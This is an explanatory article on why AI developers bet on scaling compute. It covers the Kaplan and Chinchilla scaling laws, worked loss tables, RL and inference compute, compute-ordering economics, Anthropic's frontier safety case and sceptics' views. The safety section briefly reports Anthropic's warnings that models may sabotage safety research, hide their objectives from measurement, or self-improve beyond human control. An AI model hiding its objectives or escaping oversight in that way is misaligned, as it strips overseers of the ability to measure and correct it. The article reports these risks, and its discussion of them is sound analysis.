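# The bet on scaling: why AI developers stake their plans on more compute, and what follows for safety and competition

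## What it means to bet on scaling

Scaling an AI model means making it more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), more data and a bigger network, while leaving the basic method mostly unchanged. It has been the main way to improve general-purpose AI, which can write, program and answer questions instead of doing one fixed job. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

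A developer bets on scaling when it stakes its money and plans on the expectation that more compute and data will keep making general-purpose AI more capable. This is a bet because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so a company has to order the building, the chips and the electricity before anyone has trained the model that is supposed to justify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes developers as "betting that computing power will remain important".

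### Pretraining and loss

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model, which at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

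Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69, and at 15% it is 1.90. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.9 is a perplexity of about 6.7, which means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among six or seven equally likely tokens. Losses are comparable only when people measure them on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

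Developers are staking hundreds of billions of dollars on predicting the next word because good prediction draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic and some grasp of what the writer is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss, a measure of prediction error, helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

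### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The same Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, led the work that gave the bet its numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and looked for a pattern in the losses. They found that loss falls as a power of compute:

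L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, divided optimally between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so its exact value has no fundamental meaning, according to the paper. The important number is the exponent, 0.050, which is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

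The returns are poor but regular. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line across more than six orders of magnitude, and the depth or width of the network has little effect on them. A developer could therefore train a series of cheap models, extend the line, and estimate roughly what an expensive model would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

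Two years later a team at DeepMind refined the picture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because language itself is unpredictable. A / N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B / D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

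A rule of thumb estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token.

The formula shows that a bigger network does not reduce the penalty for too little text, which a single curve in C cannot show. The two teams disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between network size and text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the difference to the training schedule, which the earlier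 team had not adapted to the length of each run. To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard recipe.

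Both formulas describe the models and datasets of their day, and nobody should use their constants to plan a training run in 2026. These "laws" are curves fitted to data, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it is still unclear why this kind of loss should follow a power law at all. But when people talk about scaling, they mean the shape of the curve, so it is worth working through once with real numbers.

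### What a tenfold increase buys

Under the 20-to-1 recipe, D = 20N, so the compute rule becomes C = 120N². For a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, N is the square root of 10²⁴ / 120, or about 91 billion parameters, and D is about 1.8 trillion tokens. The network penalty is 0.0763 and the data penalty is 0.1515. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.918. The same steps give the following results for larger budgets.

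| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Perplexity | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.918 | 6.81 | |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.851 | 6.37 | 0.067 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1.804 | 6.08 | 0.047 |

Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.067. Going on to 10²⁶ lowers it by only 0.047 and takes ten times as many additional operations, so each operation lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) writes the formula compactly as L(C) ≈ E + K·C^−κ, where E is the floor, K is a constant and κ = αβ / (α + β). With the published exponents, κ is about 0.15, so halving the loss above the floor takes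 around 90 times the compute. Lu concludes that diminishing returns show up as rising costs, and that scaling can continue only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient.

The differences between rows in the table are more reliable than the levels. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published constants fit it badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The published formula would recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit supports the ratio of 20 used in the original paper. The corrected fit gives losses of 1.960, 1.912 and 1.880 for the three budgets. The falls, 0.048 and 0.032, are smaller than those in the table but follow the same pattern. The floor, though, rises from 1.69 to 1.82.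 That shift is bigger than the entire gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, and it puts the new floor above the loss that the old constants predict for 10²⁶ FLOP. Any argument from the formula that scaling is close to its limit, or far from it, therefore depends on a number that the data determine poorly.

The 10²⁶ row is also a long extrapolation. It assumes more than 170 times Chinchilla's training compute, and Chinchilla was already far larger than the models used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it and found that the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

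### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A hundredfold increase in compute that lowers the loss from 1.92 to 1.80 seems like a poor investment, since it raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token from only 14.7% to 16.5%.

Chinchilla and Gopher differ little in loss but substantially in what they can do. The formula gives a loss gap of about 0.057 between them, slightly less than the gain from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in the table. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. The gains were uneven (Chinchilla did worse on college mathematics, 32% against 37%), and one pair of models is thin evidence for how loss relates to exam scores in general.

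Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Once a model can finish common phrases, further improvement has to come from the hard tokens, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, which require knowledge or reasoning. Errors also compound. In a task of 100 steps where any mistake means failure, raising the success rate of each step from 97% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 5% to 37%. No formula converts loss into success per step, but the example shows how smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden jump in performance on a task. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree on how predictable such jumps are.

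Loss has fallen similarly in recent models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these numbers are far below those in the table because OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. Both better methods and more compute contributed to the fall.

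### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Until about 2024, "scaling" nearly always meant bigger pretraining runs. Developers can now also use more compute in two other ways, which the formulas above don't cover.

One is reinforcement learning, or RL, a later stage of training. The model produces answers or takes actions, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. RL used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent under 4% as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its model R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models,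 o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether RL scales as predictably as pretraining does. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b sets the steepness of the curve. With b = 1, a run of ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and more compute can add little after that. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the curve closely matched the results at 100,000.

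This ceiling is specific to one combination of model, method and problem set, so it is weaker evidence against the bet than it may seem. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and using more precise arithmetic in a model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. Some flattening is also built into the measure, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The curve does show that a developer cannot improve forever by running one recipe on one set of problems for longer.

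The other new place to add compute is inference, which is when someone runs the finished model. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses far more compute than one that replies at once. OpenAI publicly demonstrated this approach in September 2024 with o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 improved steadily both with more RL and with more time to think. On AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. That gain combines the effects of training and thinking time. With the model held fixed, more inference compute also raised o1's score, to 83% when it made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, and to 93% when a learned scoring system picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

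A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every use. Since training takes 6N operations per token and generating text takes 2N, the total cost of inference exceeds the cost of pretraining once users have generated more than three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This is one reason developers rely less on the 20-to-1 recipe, which minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual response: training a smaller model on far more text than the recipe calls for, so that it is cheap to run.

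### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the models that use the most of it grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figures, updated in November 2026, show the same rate since 2020, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months.

Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, is growing alongside compute. If a new technique matches last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Bengio and colleagues put its growth at two- to sixfold a year, a wide range that rests on a single 2024 study. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on a range of tests. As a simplification, multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency gives a yearly gain equivalent to 10 to 30 times the compute, or one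 to one and a half rows of the table above.

Efficiency also means that the best model need not come from the biggest training run. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the other leader of the 2020 study, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It is a reason to be cautious about ranking developers by the size of their largest run.

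### Three claims inside the bet

People argue about "scaling" as though it were one proposition. A developer that stakes its future on it needs at least three things to be true:

- More compute keeps improving models.
- The improvement is general, and valuable enough that people will pay for it.
- Developers can obtain the chips, power, data and money for long enough.

Each can fail while the others hold. Models might stop improving because pretraining loss is close to the lowest it can go, or good text has run out, and because RL can bring little further gain on the problems developers know how to score. Trouble with just one of these methods would not show that scaling had stopped working, since a developer whose pretraining runs disappoint can still move its compute to RL or to longer reasoning.

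Scaling may improve some abilities without improving others, and the rise of RL has made this concern more pressing. Pretraining on broad text tends to improve many abilities together, whereas RL rewards whatever the developer can score. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The models had 12 and 14 billion parameters and the training runs were short, so the results provide little direct evidence about the largest systems, whose developers train on a much wider mix of tasks. They do show that a rising score in the training domain is weak evidence of progress elsewhere. Even a general improvement could be worth less than it costs.

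The third claim, about supply and finance, can fail even if the scaling laws hold perfectly. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which accounts for only a small part of a fivefold yearly increase in training compute. Most of the rest has to come from spending more, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year. This claim therefore depends on the one about value, because investors will not fund such increases indefinitely without revenue, even if the loss keeps falling. If customers do not pay enough for what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do, the 10²⁷ FLOP run may never happen, even though the formula gives a predicted loss for it (1.77).

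## Why leading developers make the bet

### Where the bet came from

The bet is older than the scaling laws that now support it. In March 2019, ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern RL, reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power win in the end, by a large margin. He argued that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers plan as if it did not. With a fixed amount of compute, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in human knowledge, such as which chess positions experts like. That works for about as long as a typical research project lasts. Soon afterwards, far more compute becomes available, and a simpler program that searches or learns on a larger scale overtakes the hand-built one.

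Sutton's argument only partly supports today's budgets. It helps a researcher choose a method, but cheaper chips account for only a small part of the yearly growth in training compute, and the argument doesn't settle whether anyone should pay for the rest.

OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in 2015, decided to make the bet. In the same week as Sutton's essay, it announced a new company that could take investors' money, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

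The first striking result came in May 2020 with GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, admitted in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* to being surprised, like most observers, that such a jump in size had not run into diminishing returns. The loss was following its usual flattening curve, but the model had surprising abilities, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. The essay's hypothesis is that neural networks given more data and compute learn increasingly general abilities, including ones that smaller networks lack. This is a much stronger claim than a scaling law, which only predicts the loss, and a developer needs the stronger claim to hold if it is going to sell the resulting model.

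### Predictability and failed forecasts

A developer can order compute for a set price and delivery date, which it can't do with new ideas. That matters to a company that has to raise money years ahead, because it can use the scaling laws to give investors a forecast. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote there that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

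But the formulas predict only loss, and investors get their money back from revenue. Nobody has fitted a curve that predicts how much customers will pay when the loss falls by 0.05. So the formulas help developers plan the technical side, but developers still have to use their judgement to estimate revenue.

Developers can also point to a series of predictions that scaling would soon disappoint. According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, the consensus in 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing and that the model was a colossal waste of compute for moderate gains on tests. A later LessWrong forum post, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract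 reasoning but little would come of it.

By 2024 OpenAI's o1 was solving most of the problems on AIME, the school mathematics competition. This counts against the forecast but does not quite refute it, because the post was about bigger text predictors, and o1 improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. The post may have been partly right about the method but wrong about the business, because developers found another way to use the same kind of chips.

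How much this record should count is less clear, because any trend that eventually ends will first outlive many predictions of its end. Failed forecasts are better evidence about the forecasters than about the next tenfold increase in compute. A mistake would also cost more now. A developer that was wrong about GPT-3 would have wasted millions of dollars, while Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

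### Compute as research labour

Developers use their chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and can now also use them to run AI agents that do part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a crude measure, since models make all code easier to write, including code that adds little. But the direction of the change is clear enough. Engineers began by copying snippets from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

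Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to describe a possible next stage in which agents would build and train models themselves, and Claude would continuously improve Claude. In June the company wrote that AI had not yet reached that stage. By October, closing the loop had become part of its case to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, identifies closing the loop as the core business plan and finds Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

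Agents that can do research would give developers a new reason to bet on scaling, because a company could buy some of the labour that produces ideas by buying compute. This partly answers the common objection that progress comes from ideas and that a company could spend its money better on finding them. How far the argument holds depends on what limits research. A developer that believes it will expect a shortage of chips to reduce its sales and also to leave it with fewer research agents, so that its rivals' methods improve faster than its own.

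When customers do not need all of a developer's chips, the developer can always use the rest for research, but that research earns no revenue until it produces something that people buy.

### Ordering compute before the demand exists

Executives at the largest technology companies have said they would rather overspend on AI than fall behind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for the infrastructure. In September 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

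According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because a company that did so would go bankrupt if demand fell short. He also signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much.

A small example with illustrative numbers shows why sensible people can disagree about this. A developer has revenue of $10 billion this year and must order next year's compute now, and it must pay for all of that compute even if customers use less. Demand will either triple to $30 billion or grow tenfold to $100 billion. Each dollar of compute supports up to two dollars of revenue, so the developer needs $15 billion of compute in the slow case and $50 billion in the fast one. The table shows revenue minus the compute bill, ignoring salaries and other costs.

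| Compute ordered | Result if demand triples | Result if demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | +$15 billion | +$15 billion |
| $30 billion | $0 | +$30 billion |
| $50 billion | −$20 billion | +$50 billion |

Anthropic's results give these assumptions some support. According to Forlini, the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so its revenue was slightly more than twice its compute spending. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.585 billion in 2025, an average of more than tenfold a year, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Growth then slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz notes, but a year at that rate would still multiply revenue by 4.4.

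If demand only triples, a developer that ordered $50 billion of compute ends up $35 billion worse off than if it had ordered $15 billion. If demand grows tenfold, a developer that ordered $15 billion misses out on exactly the same amount. At even odds all three orders earn $15 billion on average, and they differ only in how much the developer can lose. More generally, if a dollar of compute can earn *r* dollars, an extra dollar of capacity pays for itself on average only when the chance of selling it is greater than 1/*r*. (Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.)

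So fast growth alone does not make underinvesting the worse mistake, but losing customers permanently could. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced it would double its own limits, according to Axios. Suppose the customers a developer turns away in the fast case would have brought it another $20 billion in later profit. Ordering too little would then cost $55 billion, compared with $35 billion for ordering too much, and the large order would be the better choice if the chance of tenfold growth exceeded 39%.

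The risk of bankruptcy favors a smaller order. Suppose the developer has only $10 billion in reserve. A $20 billion loss would bankrupt it, and its owners would also lose future profits worth $100 billion. Ordering too much would then cost $135 billion, and even counting the customers lost by ordering too little, the large order makes sense only if the chance of tenfold growth is above 71%.

The executives may therefore all be right about their own companies. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that could pay for a few half-empty data centres. A company that depends on selling AI has much less room for error, so it should not rely on the same argument.

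Anthropic has nevertheless ordered so much compute that it needs rapid growth to pay for it. US law requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to sign its S-1, so the filing is the closest thing outsiders have to a joint account of the decision from both executives. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*, quote Anthropic's admission that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of usage, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years, which passes some of the risk on to them. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of such contracted future revenue. Its obligations for the twelve months from the end of September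 come to $70.7 billion, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A large cash reserve would help Anthropic through one bad year, but the plan only works if sales keep growing.

### When someone else carries the loss

The example assumes that the developer bears all its own losses. Suppose instead that its suppliers agree to absorb any loss beyond the first $5 billion to keep it in business. Suppose also that the chance of tenfold growth is 40%, leaving out the extra costs of lost customers and bankruptcy. The $50 billion order then earns the developer and its suppliers a combined $8 billion on average, compared with $15 billion for the small order. But the large order earns the developer's owners $17 billion on average, because they keep all of the gain and bear only a quarter of the loss. Choosing the large order therefore earns the owners $2 billion more on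 average, even though it lowers the average combined return by $7 billion.

Some of Anthropic's arrangements lean this way. It rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel the contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX could be left with the chips if demand collapsed, but it could also take them back when Anthropic needed them most. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. A supplier with that many ties stands to lose more than rent if Anthropic fails, so it has a reason to renegotiate.

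This does not show that Anthropic orders recklessly because others will pay. It owes large sums regardless of usage, which is evidence against that idea. Lenders who foresee the problem can also charge more or lend less, though this check is weakest when the lender has its own reasons to want the chips sold or shares the borrower's optimism.

The two-to-one ratio may also be too high for the next dollar of compute, because it is an average and the last data centre a company orders probably serves less valuable work than the first. If several developers order heavily at once, the new capacity may push prices down for all of them. If revenue fell from $2 to $1.50 per dollar of compute, a developer would need a 67% chance of selling extra capacity to break even, up from 50%. Herrera and Kahn point out that Anthropic warns investors it may have to cut its prices.

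### The safety case for building at the frontier

Anthropic also gives a reason for making the bet that doesn't depend on the expected profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That purpose, according to its *S-1*, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company argues that pursuing this purpose requires models at or near the highest level of capability.

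Part of the argument is that understanding the risks of powerful AI requires powerful AI to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei describes current models, by contrast, as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

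The other part is about influence. Amodei describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly fast. If a careful company also succeeds commercially, its rivals may feel pressure to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The essay's example, still in progress, is that Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's and wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

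That offer slightly weakens the research argument. If outsiders with good access can examine training methods and finished models, they can study frontier AI without building it. They still need a developer willing to give them that access, and Anthropic can reasonably reply that somebody has to be that developer.

The more serious objection is that a careful developer at the frontier still adds to the competition there. Every strong model it releases gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and it needs revenue from strong models to pay for the compute it has ordered. Neither good intentions nor Anthropic's unusual ownership structure removes that pressure. The structure gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, which protects them from impatient investors, but the company must still pay its suppliers.

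Anthropic replies that stopping alone would achieve little, since others would carry on. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. The State of Brand, an online publication, objects that this promise requires no sacrifice from the company for now, because it depends on systems for verifying a pause that do not exist and that Anthropic concedes could take well over a decade to build.

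Anthropic's case for staying in the race depends largely on what would happen if it held back. If its rivals would reach the same capabilities at about the same time anyway, it would lose influence by holding back and barely delay them. If its own work brings those capabilities forward or pushes its rivals to move faster, it is helping to create the race it cites as its reason for staying in. No one can observe what would happen without Anthropic, and the company has an obvious interest in concluding that its rivals would get there just as soon.

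Automated research sharpens the conflict. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The prospectus a month later made recursive self-improvement central to the business, on Mowshowitz's reading, and apart from the access for outside evaluators, Anthropic does not plan to slow down on its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at hiding their objectives.

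## Why some researchers expect present methods to run out

When Anthropic warns investors about misaligned models, it assumes that today's methods lead to AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Some of the people who invented those methods doubt this, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist; Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks; and Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that defenders of scaling often quote. All three accept that language models will keep improving for a while, but they deny that more compute applied to the same methods will produce fully general AI, meaning a system that can do, or learn to do, any job a person can.

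That argument is stronger than one based on a flattening curve of benchmark scores. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and concluded that a further tenfold increase in compute would soon add only a point or two. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve would have flattened whatever the models were learning, as with success rates in RL. Shukla also told businesses that the next generation of models would be only marginally better, which proved wrong within a year.

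The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report it published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom were academics, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

That figure is now out of date, though people still quote it. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered before nearly all the results that make 2026 look different. The wording matters too, because few developers rely on scaling alone. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" and still expected OpenAI to succeed by inventing something new along the way. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat scaling and a change of paradigm as separate routes from human-level AI to superintelligence,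 which developers could follow at the same time. They also allow that the current paradigm may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

### Sutskever: models generalise too poorly

Generalisation is the extent to which training on some problems improves performance on others. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this is the fundamental problem. Patel's interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, starts from the puzzle that models did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about the second, bring back the first.

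Sutskever's explanation starts with how developers choose what to train on. Pretraining uses all the text there is, but in RL developers must choose which problems the model will practise, and they tend to base them on the tests the public will use to judge it. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

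Sutskever accepts that people learn tasks involving vision and movement quickly because evolution gave them a head start. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes that evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way. If people still learn them from fewer examples than models do, and more reliably, then people must have a better general way of learning. Sutskever has ideas about what it is but declined to discuss them. He also said that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make them harder to match.

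He therefore predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He said present methods "will go some distance and then peter out", though the companies using them might still earn enormous revenue. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years and to need a method that nobody has yet.

A year after the forecast, progress has not stalled. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, and they could not have memorised the answers because none existed yet. But the forecast did not include a date for the stall, so one year of progress cannot refute it.

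The argument also has a gap, because although people show that better learning is possible, a worse learner might still reach the same skills with vastly more practice. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, a developer can try to supply them, and in mathematics and programming a computer can generate the problems and mark the answers. Poor generalisation should hurt most where practice is slow or hard to score, as it is in founding a company.

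### LeCun: models of text are not models of the world

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, thinks language models learn to predict the wrong thing. He wants a world model, which is a network that takes the current state of the world, *s*, and a possible action, *a*, and predicts the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A system with a good world model can plan by simulating sequences of actions and picking the one predicted to end closest to its goal.

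His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, adds that the network should predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than its pixels. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, so a network trained to predict such details will waste its capacity.

LeCun does not think text can make up for this, because people write down little of what they know about how objects behave. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours at roughly two million bytes a second), about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is suggestive, but people born blind reason well without most of those bytes.

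His second argument is that errors compound. Suppose that each token has a probability *e*, independent of the other tokens, of making the answer wrong in a way that later tokens can't correct. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000, so on this argument models should almost always fail at long pieces of work.

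Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A model that has learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length can notice an error and go back, so the formula is wrong to assume that a mistake is final.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that it could not yet do so. The gap LeCun describes is therefore real, but it may not have the cause he gives. There is also far less robot data than text, and more data might close the gap without a new kind of network.

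### Sutton: intelligence comes from experience

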